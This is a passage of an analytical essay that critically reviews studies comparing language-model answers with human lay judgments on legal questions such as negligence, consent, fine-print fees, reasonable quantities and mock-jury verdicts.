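The cost result is less favorable to the models. If people hardly react to cost, a model that reacts strongly to it is wrong about them, even if it reacts more strongly to common practice. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal writing that cost should matter, or that people may care slightly about cost and Jaeger's experiment was too small to show it. Arbel proposes repeating the human study with more participants to settle the question.

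Jaeger had already run a second experiment, with 111 participants and a much wider contrast in cost. The precaution cost either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times as much, which should have made a weak sensitivity to cost easier to see. The effect was −0.18 points, meaning that participants judged companies very slightly more harshly for skipping the expensive precaution than for skipping the inexpensive one. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point either way. People may care a little about cost, but far less than the models' 4.41 points would suggest.

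The second experiment also makes the human benchmark for common practice less certain. Jaeger used the same figures of 10% and 90%, but the effect fell from 4.98 points in the first experiment to 3.02 in the second, for a weighted average of about 4.0. Arbel compared the models only with the first experiment. The models' reaction was about twice as large as people's in that experiment, and about 2.4 times as large as the average across both.

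Whether practice outweighs cost also depends on how much the researcher varies each. Arbel copied the milder cost contrast from the first experiment. Without personas, the models' answers moved 8.50 points for practice and 6.75 for cost, so practice had only a slightly larger effect. Cost might have had the larger effect if the precaution had cost nine times the expected harm instead of one and a half times. Practice still outweighed cost for people in that harder test, which would be cheap to run on models.

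Part of the models' overreaction could come from the scoring. A juror who switches verdict moves 9 points if their confidence is 4 in both verdicts, but 19 points if it is 9 in both. A chatbot that usually reports high confidence would therefore look more sensitive to a fact than people are, even if it changed its verdict no more often. Comparing only the verdicts would avoid this problem, and a court would probably care more about them.

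### A lie about the points and a lie about the purchase

Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, studied whether people think someone has consented if the other side lied. In the story that Arbel copied, Steve is close to earning a free trip to Europe through a store's loyalty card. To get the points, he orders a $50 toy that he plans to give to charity. In one version, the salesperson falsely says that the purchase earns points. In the other, the salesperson lies about the toy, and Steve receives a camera instead of a bicycle. Sommers calls the lie about the points material, because it concerns what Steve cares about, and the lie about the toy essential, because it concerns what he is buying.

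Arbel reports that people understood that the points mattered more to Steve. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the importance of the points at 6.31 and that of the toy at 5.46. Yet they saw more consent when the salesperson lied about the points (4.72) than about the toy (3.68). In their view, Steve agreed to buy a toy and got one, even though he lost the only thing he wanted from the deal.

Sommers divided 604 participants among three stories with two versions each, so only about 100 people read each version of Steve's. The other stories were about a tattoo and a medical examination. In the medical story, a man volunteers as a practice patient to help students learn, and a professor lies to him about either whether the students will learn anything or which part of his body will be examined. The difference in consent between the two versions was similar in all three stories. Arbel reran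 only Steve's, so the evidence about people is broader than the evidence about models.

Eight models answered as 202 personas. They rated the importance of the points at 6.41 and of the toy at 5.00, the same order as people. That order is easy to get right, since the story makes clear that Steve is shopping for points. The consent ratings are a better test. The models gave 2.42 for the lie about the points and 2.08 for the lie about the toy. This difference is in the same direction as people's, but at 0.35 it is only a third of the 1.04 found in people.

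Seven of the eight models shifted their answers in the same direction as people on consent, and seven did so on importance. Arbel concludes that seven models reproduced both effects, but these may not be the same seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted slightly in the opposite direction from people on consent (−0.10) but strongly in the same direction on importance (+1.89). As few as six models may have reproduced both effects.

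The models also gave far lower consent ratings than people did in both versions. When the salesperson lied about the points, people's average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards saying that Steve had consented. The models' ratings were clearly below the midpoint. A judge who asked a model whether people would say Steve consented would probably get the wrong answer.

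Arbel suspects that developers' safety training makes chatbots reluctant to find consent where someone has lied, but admits this is speculative. The reluctance may also come from legal writing. According to Sommers, the standard legal view is that consent obtained by a material lie is not consent, and the models' low ratings fit that view better than lay opinion.

One way to test whether models change their answers when people do would be to compare lies with threats. In another of Sommers's experiments, a woman agrees to sleep with a man either because he lies about being married or because he threatens to spread an embarrassing secret about her. People rated the two acts as about equally wrong, but they rated consent about 44 points higher on a 100-point scale after the lie. If models rated consent low in both cases, their answers would match the standard legal view rather than ordinary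 people's judgment.

It is also hard to predict from Steve's story what people would think about other lies, because there is no agreed test for what is essential to an act. A lie about a used car's mileage, for instance, might concern the car itself or only a detail of it. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that explaining people's answers by what is essential to an act is circular unless researchers can measure essence without asking about consent. Until they can, a model's success with a bicycle and a camera is little evidence of how it would handle the car.

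### The fee in the fine print

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) based the story in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* on a Federal Trade Commission case against a car-loan company. William buys a car on a payment plan called "Frank's No Fee Financing", and the salesperson tells him it has no fees. He signs the paperwork without reading it. Under the small print, he owes a $2.99 fee for every payment, which will come to several hundred dollars over five years.

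The researchers put three statements about William to 57 laypeople recruited online and to 57 students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools, most of them at alumni reunions. The table shows each group's average agreement with each statement, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Laypeople | Law-trained group |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 5.65 | 4.35 |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 | 3.51 |
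| It is fair to make William pay | 3.26 | 2.79 |

(In a footnote, Arbel instead gives the original sample as 56 laypeople and 92 clerks in California courts, although the main text describes the law-trained group as coming from Harvard and Yale.)

All eight models ranked the three statements in the same order as laypeople. Arbel takes this as a sign that models share what scholars call lay contract formalism, the belief that a signature is binding whatever the seller said beforehand. But the law-trained group gave the same ranking, so it cannot show which group the models resemble.

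Arbel also reports that 23 of the models' 24 average ratings were within one standard deviation of the lay average. This is a very loose test, because the standard deviations of the lay ratings were around 2 points on a 7-point scale. The law-trained group would pass it on all three statements, and so would a program that always answered 4.

A stricter comparison treats each set of three averages as a point in space and measures the straight-line distance between points:

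distance = √((difference on court)² + (difference on consent)² + (difference on fairness)²)

The two human groups are about 1.9 points apart on this measure. Five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the law-trained group. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more would be closer to the laypeople 36% of the time. Arbel acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, but later concludes that models with personas "speak in lay registers", which the data do not support.

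The separate ratings add little to the case. On consent, the models' average was about midway between the two human groups. On fairness, it was significantly below the lay average, but the two groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.21), so fairness ratings are a poor way to distinguish them. Only the models' prediction about the court was clearly close to lay opinion. A model could also reach that prediction from legal writing, by applying the general rule that people are bound by what they sign. Arbel notes that some courts might not consider the fee deceptive.

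A later experiment in the same research offers a better test. The researchers varied whether the seller had lied. According to the published version, *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, the lie had little effect on whether laypeople expected the contract to be enforced. A researcher could check whether it also has little effect on models' answers.

These tests are valuable because any fact a researcher chooses to change will probably look relevant. A model that reacted to every such fact in the obvious direction would match people whenever they reacted that way, and its error would appear only when they did not react. The clearest such case in Arbel's results is the cost of precautions, which the models treated as important and people did not.

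### What the personas changed

In the negligence experiment, personas reduced the models' error on cost from 5.64 points to 3.30, but increased their error on common practice from 3.52 to 4.72. Arbel could not rule out that personas merely add random variation, but that would tend to shrink both effects, and the effect of common practice grew. The pattern fits better with personas moving the models away from the cost-benefit reasoning of legal textbooks and towards relying on what other people do. Since the models already gave too much weight to common practice, the personas made them less accurate on the one fact that had clearly influenced people.

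In the consent experiment, personas mainly made the models give fewer extreme answers. When the models rated how much the points mattered to Steve, about 73% of ratings were at the maximum of 7 without personas and about 42% with them. Personas did not correct the low consent ratings. In the fees experiment, six of the eight models moved closer to laypeople when given personas, by about 0.3 points per statement on average. Whether this improvement is statistically significant depends on the test. Counting how many models moved closer gives p = 0.145, while comparing the distances gives p = 0.049.

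Personas therefore helped slightly on average, but the average is not much use for a particular question. The negligence results suggest leaving personas out when the dispute is about whether a company should have followed its industry's custom and including them when it is about whether a precaution was worth its cost, though many negligence cases involve both.

No model was closest to people throughout, so choosing a better model does not solve the problem either. Mistral Medium came closest on negligence, with effects of 7.42 points for common practice and 1.69 for cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer on common practice alone, at 6.23, but it exaggerated the effect of cost so much that cost mattered more than common practice, the reverse of the order for people. On consent, Grok-4-Fast came closest with personas and GPT-5 Chat without them. On the hidden fee, Mistral Medium was one of the three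 models that answered more like the law-trained group. When eight models are compared, one will always come first, partly by luck.

### Right direction, wrong size

If models always exaggerated people's reactions by the same factor, a court could divide the models' reactions by that factor to estimate people's. The table compares how much people's and models' answers changed, using the results with personas.

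| Change in the story | People | Models | Models ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common, not rare: negligence | 4.98 | 9.71 | 1.9 |
| Precaution cheap, not expensive: negligence | 1.11 | 4.41 | 4.0 |
| Lie about points, not toy: importance | 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.6 |
| Lie about points, not toy: consent | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

The changes in the models' answers ranged from about a third to four times the size of the changes in people's. Even within Steve's story, the models exaggerated one reaction and understated the other. If changing a fact in a new case moved a model's answers by 3 points, it might move people's by less than 1 point or by nearly 9. A correction that works for one legal question could make the answer to another less accurate.

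Arbel accepts much of this, and concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. The evidence that models match the direction of people's reactions is good for these stories, but limited. Of the four changes in the table, people's reaction to cost was too small to give a clear direction to match, and the importance of the points was obvious from the story. That leaves common practice and consent as evidence. GPT-4's success at predicting the results of American survey experiments provides broader support, but few of the effects in such tests concern legal standards, so Arbel's two results are still useful.

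### Textbooks, or the studies themselves

Arbel argues that the models learned from everyday talk, not legal doctrine. This argument works only if legal texts clearly support the opposite answer, which they don't. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a model could learn from legal texts that common practice matters. Jaeger's participants also read a standard jury instruction about ordinary care before each verdict, and Jaeger concedes that such wording fits a standard based on other people's conduct better than one based on cost.

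The consent result is even less of a contradiction. Sommers found that lay opinion roughly follows an old legal distinction, under which a lie about the act itself ("fraud in the factum") cancels consent but a lie about a side issue ("fraud in the inducement") does not. Courts have used the distinction to explain why impersonating a woman's partner to have sex with her is rape but lying about one's job to do so is not. Scholars have criticised it at length, so a model has plenty of text about it to learn from. Arbel's footnotes cite a similar rule from the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. A model trained only on law books could have put Steve's two versions in the right order.

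Even a result that contradicted legal doctrine could have come from the human studies, because Jaeger and Sommers both printed their stories in full. Some of the material had circulated for much longer. One of Jaeger's stories retells the 1837 haystack case with a defendant called Menlove Farms, and two others adapt stories from the 1998 experiments on punitive damages.

The models' mistakes make them poor measures of lay judgment, but they are also the best evidence that the models were not simply repeating these articles. According to Jaeger's abstract, participants' judgments never depended on whether a precaution was worth its cost, so a model repeating that finding would have ignored cost. According to Sommers's abstract, most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud, but the models mostly answered that Steve had not consented.

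Partial copying is harder to rule out. A model could have learned from Jaeger's article that common practice matters and from textbooks that cost matters, and its answers would then look much like the ones Arbel obtained.

Repeating the same experiments on newer models would not settle whether models change their answers when people do. All eight models Arbel tested date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, which may well come closer to people's answers. But Arbel has put the article, code and data online, and models trained since then could have learned from those as well as from the original studies. A better score on the same stories would therefore be harder to interpret than the first.

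## Whether models match the level and spread of people's answers

Arbel's reruns tested whether models react to a changed fact as people do. But many legal disputes are about an amount, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. A model could react correctly to every change in the facts and still put the amount too high. It could also get the typical amount right but repeat it nearly every time, when people's answers would vary a lot.

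Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco looked for both kinds of error in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). They asked 26 language models and 500 people recruited online about 25 amounts that the law judges, or might judge, for reasonableness. These included the length of a traffic stop and the interest rate on a loan.

### Between the average and the ideal

Thirteen of the questions come from Tobia's *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), which divided 217 people into four groups. One group estimated the average amount of each quantity, another the ideal amount, a third the reasonable amount, and the fourth the legally reasonable amount, after reading how jurors use the idea. In both reasonableness groups, the mean answer fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities. For example, people thought criminal defendants wait 17.1 weeks for trial on average, 6.9 weeks would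 be ideal, and 9.6 weeks would be legally reasonable.

A model could therefore go wrong by reporting what usually happens, or what ought to happen, instead of what people would accept. Patel and colleagues asked roughly half of their participants for ideal amounts and the rest for reasonable ones, to see whether models erred towards the ideal. They asked the models only for reasonable amounts.

Six companies released the models in 2024 or 2025. Each model answered every question 20 times, without a persona or an explanation of its reasoning. People and models were both told to imagine judging the "legally reasonable" quantity in a legal setting. People took under seven minutes on average to finish the survey, or about 16 seconds a question, so their answers are first impressions.

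### Spread, distribution and direction

Patel and colleagues ran three statistical tests on each question. The test of spread compares how far human and model answers typically lie from their own group's median. The test of distribution calculates the share of human answers and the share of model answers at or below every possible amount, and records the largest gap between the two shares. The test of direction pairs model answers with human ones and measures how often the model's is higher, splitting ties evenly, so 50% means that neither group tends to give higher answers.

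Models differed from people in spread on 20 of the 25 questions, in distribution on 23 and in direction on 19. Only two questions, about construction delays and a co-worker's inappropriate comments, showed no significant difference on any test. But most of the shifts were moderate. One side gave the higher answer in at least 80% of pairings on just four questions, about safety spending, lawyers' fees, immigrant detention and false mileage on a used car.

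The size of a difference matters more here than its statistical significance. Most questions have about 500 model answers, so the tests can detect very small differences. The tests also treat those answers as independent, although only 26 models produced them. The table gives the median answer to each of five questions and the median distance of answers from that median, a measure of spread that a few extreme answers can't distort.

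| Question | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

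Patel and colleagues conclude that models track people's judgments fairly well, and that the models' typical answer was not "wildly divergent" on any question. That conclusion is reasonable for traffic stops but hard to accept for detention, where the models' median was nine times people's median, or for safety spending, where it was a third of people's median.

Models' answers usually varied less than people's. On the 22 questions for which the researchers list this measure of spread, models varied less on 13, equally on four and more on five, including the question on detention. On landlord notice, by contrast, models almost always answered 24 hours. A single chatbot's answers would probably vary even less, because these figures include disagreements between 26 models, and a judge would normally consult only one or two.

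### A lean towards governments and companies

Patel and colleagues also report that models favoured the government. Compared with people, models allowed longer traffic stops, longer waits for trial and longer detention of immigrants. They also let the police track a suspect's car without a warrant for longer, with a median of 2 against people's 1. (The question asked for weeks, but the article's text gives these figures in days.)

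The difference was reversed on a fifth question about government power, which was about how much a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a public park. At least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, and people tended to name higher prices. Four out of five questions leaning the same way is weak evidence of a general tendency, since a fair coin flipped five times lands heads at least four times about 19% of the time.

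The evidence on companies is more mixed, with models' answers more lenient than people's on some questions and stricter on others. Models gave lower figures than people for carmakers' expected spending on safety, and a longer period for which an employer could keep a former employee from working for competitors (12 months, compared with people's median of 6). But they also gave lower figures for acceptable data breaches at technology companies and for the unexpected costs allowed to a builder on a $10,000 contract.

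The question about pollution is ambiguous. Patel and colleagues interpret the models' lower figure as greater trust in companies. But the question asked for the *reasonable* likelihood that a company would pollute again, which could also mean the highest risk anyone should accept. On that reading, the models' 30% is stricter than people's 50%. Tobia's participants put the average likelihood at 54% and the ideal at 32%, so the models' answer is close to what people would like to happen, while people's answer is close to what they expect.

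The safety question has a similar problem. The models' answer of 5% is well below even the 12.8% that Tobia's participants thought carmakers spend on average. It may reflect leniency towards carmakers or more realistic figures about the industry. Asking the models what carmakers spend on average would help to separate these explanations.

Patel and colleagues did not choose their questions to detect favouritism, and they call for more targeted ones. A researcher could reverse the parties, for example by asking how long a company may take to refund a customer and how long a customer may take to pay a company. A model that favoured companies would allow the company more time than the customer.

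### Opinion or statute

Some of the models' answers match figures in American law. California's Civil Code, reprinted in Justia's *2023 California Code*, requires landlords to give reasonable notice before entering and presumes that 24 hours is enough. Public guidance, such as the City of Oakland's *Landlords right to enter tenants right to privacy*, repeats the figure. A model's training data would have contained the phrase "reasonable notice" next to "twenty-four hours" many times.

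Models' training data does contain an answer to the question of reasonable landlord notice, although Patel and colleagues argue that answers to questions about reasonableness are unlikely to appear there in the way that the minimum age for a US senator does. People kept less closely to that answer than the models did. Tobia's participants gave a mean of 31 hours for legally reasonable notice, and people in the later survey also tended to name longer periods than the models.

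The 90 days for detention also has a likely source. Federal law gives the government 90 days to remove someone from the country after a removal order (Justia's *2019 US Code*), and detention is mandatory during this period, according to a Supreme Court opinion on Justia. The survey question was how long the government can detain an immigrant "to remove them from the country", so the statute is close to a direct answer.

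The match is less neat than for landlords, because the law does not describe those 90 days as reasonable. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the US Supreme Court set six months as the presumptive limit on how long it is reasonable to detain someone after the removal period ends. The models' answers also varied widely, and at least half were 60 or more days away from 90. Some answers may reflect the statute, others the court decision, and others no particular source. A count of the individual answers would show whether they cluster at 90 and 180 days.

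If the models were reproducing the statute, their long detention period is not evidence that they are biased towards the government, but it is still a poor estimate of lay judgment. A tenant in California may try to show that 24 hours was too short, because the code's presumption holds only in the absence of evidence to the contrary. If the tenant's lawyer asked a chatbot what ordinary people think, it would probably repeat the code's 24 hours.

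Ordinary people know some law, and a tenant who has read a lease may say 24 hours for the same reason as the model. But nearly every model gives that answer, and many people do not. The survey's instructions may have widened this gap by asking for a legal judgment. A researcher could test this by dropping the word "legally" and seeing whether the models' answers change. Dropping the legal wording made little difference to Tobia's participants, whose mean answer on landlord notice was 32 hours without it. Recall cannot explain all of the uniformity, though, because no general rule requires carmakers to spend 5% of their profits on safety.

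### Whose answers the models resemble

Patel and colleagues also checked which demographic groups the models most resembled. They combined each group's 25 typical answers into a profile, rescaled so that answers in dollars would not outweigh answers in hours, and measured how similar it was to the models' profile. The models were closer to men than to women, to white people than to others, to people aged 45 or over than to younger people, and to graduates than to people without a bachelor's degree.

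American judges differ from the public in roughly the same ways. If the pattern is real, a judge who consulted a chatbot to escape the elite-intuition problem would get answers with similar leanings.

The differences are small, however. Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, ranged from 0.10 for sex to 0.25 for education. At 0.25, a randomly drawn simulated graduate profile would be closer to the models than a randomly drawn non-graduate one about 57% of the time. For sex the figure is 53%, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

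The reported significance levels are also misleading, because the researchers drew simulated profiles repeatedly from the same answers, about 10,000 times per group, judging by the published figures. The groups also didn't differ much to begin with. Across all 25 questions and four ways of dividing people, Patel and colleagues found only three significant differences: men gave higher permit prices and interest rates than women, and graduates gave higher lawyers' fees than non-graduates.

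Models gave a higher hourly fee for a charity's lawyer than people did in 94% of pairings, and every company's models were closer to the graduates. Anyone who knows what lawyers charge would probably give a higher figure, and models are trained on a lot of text about legal fees. Along with the 24 hours and the 90 days, this suggests a more convincing version of the worry, which is that models' answers reflect specialised knowledge more than the outlook of a social class. Judges differ from the public in the same way. About 59% of the people who judged reasonableness had at least a bachelor's degree, a much higher share than among American adults, so the gap between models and the general public could be wider than the survey found.

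### When too little disagreement is an error

A model that always gives the same figure is adequate for a court that wants a single typical figure, provided the figure is right. The lack of variation becomes an error when the court needs to know how much people disagree.

Suppose people differ over how long a shopkeeper can reasonably leave a floor wet. Their limits average nine minutes, with a standard deviation of five, and follow a bell curve. The share of people who would call ten minutes too long is:

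share = Φ((10 − average) / standard deviation)

Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For people, the share is Φ(0.2), or 58%. If a model's answers also average nine minutes but have a standard deviation of only half a minute, the share becomes Φ(2), or 98%. The model matches the average exactly but makes a divided public look nearly unanimous. A judge who relied on it might decide that reasonable minds could not differ and take the case away from the jury. The same error could hide the "significant minority" of misled consumers that the Federal Trade Commission looks for.

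Estimates of how much variety models lose differ widely. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated participants with the World Values Survey in Singapore and found that the simulated answers had, on average, only 23% to 24% of the human standard deviation. On homosexuality, which divides Singaporeans, the figure was 66% to 70%. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found a much smaller loss, with its models keeping 67% to 85% of the human variance, about as much as a standard statistical method. In that study, answers kept nearly all of their variety on questions that divide people by party but lost a lot on questions of personal judgment. Whether conduct is reasonable seems closer to a question of personal judgment.

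### Flattened groups

Persona prompts, which are meant to restore variety, can make the members of each group look too much alike. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Participants answered in their own words, some as themselves and some imitating a group they did not belong to.

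On nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than those of the group's real members. When the researchers sorted 100 answers from GPT-4 using five categories, the answers typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

For some groups, the models' answers also sounded more like those of outsiders than those of members. Answering as someone with impaired vision, one model wrote that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border" before giving its opinion on immigration. Wang and colleagues think this happens because text that mentions a group is often written by people outside it. They did not find the same problem when participants judged whether a message was offensive, a task closer to rating someone's conduct, but the models' answers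 were still too uniform. They tested models from 2023 but expect the problem to persist in newer ones.

More recent evidence partly supports this. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. Each persona included the respondent's country and personal values. The table divides the variation in answers into the part that the persona predicts and the part it does not, with the total variation among people set to 1. The bottom two figures for each model follow from the shares that Suchecki and Florès report.

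| Variation in answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not predicted by the persona | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The total variation in Gemini's answers is not far below that in people's, but simulated people with the same profile mostly agree with each other, while real people with the same profile disagree a great deal. A researcher who checked only the overall spread might miss this difference. Running each persona again restored only 12% of the missing individual variation. A court that used personas to learn what teenagers or debtors think could therefore conclude that a group agrees when its members are divided.

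Even if a model matches the spread of answers to each question, it may not combine those answers as real people do. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how close each real person's full set of answers came to that of any simulated participant. Under their main settings, all six models did worse than a program that picked each answer at random in the right proportions, ignoring the other answers. This matters when a verdict depends on several opinions. Someone who blames both the shopkeeper and the customer for a fall might favour lower damages, and a simulated group could contain too few such people even if it had the right share blaming each.

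### Similar answers from different models

Consulting more models may not recover the missing disagreement, because different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

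In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores had no proper comparison. Jiang's team compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common anyway, and collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request often counted as highly similar even when they expressed different ideas. This explains only part of the effect. Pairs in the original data passed the similarity threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and in a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the answers still used the river.

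Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. Creativity tests are very different from questions about legal standards, but nearly all of Patel's 26 models, which came from six companies, also gave the same answer, 24 hours, when asked about landlords.

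### Asking for the disagreement itself

Models seem to describe a spread of answers more accurately than they reproduce it when asked the same question repeatedly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 sessions. When they asked it to write down the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

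In one family of models whose developers published every stage of the later training, the error grew at each step. Using a model from before that training does not easily solve the problem, because *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that such models gave many more unusable answers.

Jang and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 100 questions from American opinion polls. When GPT-4o answered as 100 personas, 46% of the answers would have had to move to a different option to match the public's. When it estimated the percentages directly, the figure was 22%. To learn how far people disagree about landlord notice, it is probably better to ask a model what share of people would accept 12, 24 or 48 hours than to ask it hundreds of times for one number. An error of 22% could still turn a majority into a minority, and the polls covered opinions in general, not judgments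 of what is reasonable.

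## Simulated jurors compared with mock jurors

Most of the questions in the earlier comparisons took seconds to read, but a juror has to take in a whole case, apply a standard of proof and choose a verdict. Psychologists have long given trial transcripts to mock jurors, so researchers can give a language model the same transcripts and compare the answers.

Sun and colleagues compared language models with mock jurors using the sexual assault case from Fraser and others' 2023 experiment. They gave all 24 versions of the eight-page transcript to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without personas. Each model judged each version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 judgments. Each time, the model answered nine questions about matters such as the accuser's credibility, then estimated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict. *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* reports that the human jurors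 were 752 university students, so the study compares the models with students, not with the full range of people who serve on juries.

### Surer of guilt but slower to convict

The models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was 63.56%, compared with 58.82% for the students. Yet the models voted guilty 21% of the time, and the students 49%. These results could both hold if the models have a higher threshold for conviction. A juror who thinks a defendant is probably guilty should still acquit if there is a reasonable doubt.

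Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and that everyone in a group convicts above the same threshold. Then:

guilty share = 1 − Φ((threshold − average) / standard deviation)

The students' standard deviation ranged from 22 to 32 points, depending on the version of the case. If it was typically 27, a threshold of 59.5% produces their 49% conviction rate. The models' standard deviation was 12.34 points, so they would need a threshold of about 73.5% to convict 21% of the time. At the students' threshold, they would have convicted about 63% of the time. These figures are rough because real jurors don't all share one threshold, but the gap between them is large.

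Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' threshold may be closer than the students' to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the models' output included the explanation that a verdict of not guilty does not mean the defendant is innocent. If the models applied the standard more faithfully than the students, that made them worse predictors of the students' verdicts.

A lawyer relying on the models' ratings alone would think the prosecution's case slightly stronger than the students found it, but relying on the models' verdicts alone would make it seem much weaker. By the break-even formula, the models' average rating was about as accurate as a random sample of 32 students, while their conviction rate was about as accurate as a sample of three.

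The choice of model also mattered far more for verdicts than for ratings. The three models' average ratings were within five points of each other. Sun and colleagues report no significant difference between the models' verdicts, but their regression results contradict this. When they analysed verdicts by the defendant's social status, Claude's odds of voting guilty were less than a fiftieth of o1's. Claude must have convicted in under 1% of its answers, and the other two models in about 31% on average. GPT-4o gave the lowest ratings but convicted at least as readily as o1, which gave the highest. A researcher can therefore infer little about a model's verdict from its rating without also knowing its threshold for convicting.

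### Which facts changed the verdict

The table shows how each fact affected the odds of conviction, which are the chance of a guilty verdict divided by the chance of a not guilty verdict. A figure of 2 means the change in the case doubled those odds.

| Change in the case | Students | Models' odds of a guilty verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Five allegations, not one | More guilty verdicts | × 18.16 |
| White defendant, not Black | More guilty verdicts | × 1.58 |
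| Complaint after 5 years, not 35 | No robust effect | × 1.60 |
| Dentist, not landscaper | No robust effect | × 1.25 |

The models matched the direction of both effects that Fraser and others had found in people. The effect of extra allegations was enormous. Given the overall conviction rate of 21%, the models must have convicted roughly 3% of the time with one accuser and 39% with five. The effect of race was much smaller, at roughly 18% for Black defendants and 24% for white ones. (The published test of race on the probability ratings repeats the figures for delay, apparently by mistake, so the verdicts are better evidence.)

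The match on race is more informative, because fewer people would have guessed that result. Sun and colleagues found that the models rated the white defendant as a more typical sex offender, which partly explained the difference. But the models could also have learned the result from the original article, which predates them.

The models also reacted to two facts that had no robust effect on students: whether the case involved a dentist or a landscaper, and how long the accuser delayed reporting. Sample size could explain the first discrepancy, since a study of 752 students would miss an effect as small as the models' about two times in three. That explanation is less convincing for delay, where the models' effect was larger. Some human evidence on delay also points the other way. *The Effect of Delayed Reporting on Mock-Juror Decision-Making* (Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo, 2021) found that 319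 mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts after a 25-year delay than after a 15-year one. The models seem to have relied on the simpler idea that memory fades, since they rated the accuser's memory as weaker when the delay was longer.

Sun and colleagues then showed the models two transcripts side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. o1 always chose the landscaper over the dentist, although the models had convicted the dentist slightly more often when they read one transcript at a time. A lawyer could therefore get one answer by asking a chatbot to compare two versions of a defendant and the opposite answer by testing each version in a separate session.

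### Four ways to word a confession

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) examines a question on which American judges have to estimate jurors' reactions. The question arises when two defendants are tried together and one has confessed to the police but does not testify. The confession also implicates the other defendant, whose lawyer cannot cross-examine the one who confessed. Courts sometimes let the jury hear an edited version and instruct jurors not to use it against the other defendant. Whether that is fair depends partly on how strongly the edited version still points to that defendant.

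About 1,200 American adults who said they were eligible for jury service read about two men, George and William, on trial together for robbery. Each participant saw one of four versions of George's confession. In the first, George said that he and William committed the robbery. The second replaced William's name with "the other person", and the third replaced it with a blank. In the fourth, George described a conversation during the drive to the crime, and William's own testimony later placed him in the car. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty.

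Harrington and Stillwell gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the same cases, along with each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, so each participant had a simulated counterpart in each model. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the participant's rating and the counterpart's, and the mean signed error shows whether the model tended to rate too high or too low.

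| Source | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| People, measured from their own average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell conclude that even the best model is less consistent than real jurors, but the table uses different measures for the two. The human figure, in the first row, is the average distance between a person and the human average. The models' figures, in the other rows, are distances between a simulated juror and one real person. If two people rate the confession 4 and 8, each is 2 points from their average and 4 points from the other.

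A fair comparison would ask how far apart two randomly chosen people are. If ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

average distance from the mean = σ√(2/π)

average distance between two people = 2σ/√π

The second is √2 times the first, so with a human figure of 2.03, two random people would differ by about 2.87 points. That may be a little high for two people who read the same version, because the 2.03 appears to include differences between the four versions. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as close to each participant as another participant would have been, and possibly slightly closer. Gemini was about as close or somewhat further off, and only Claude was clearly further off. The article's significance tests do not address this comparison, because they also compare the models with 2.03.

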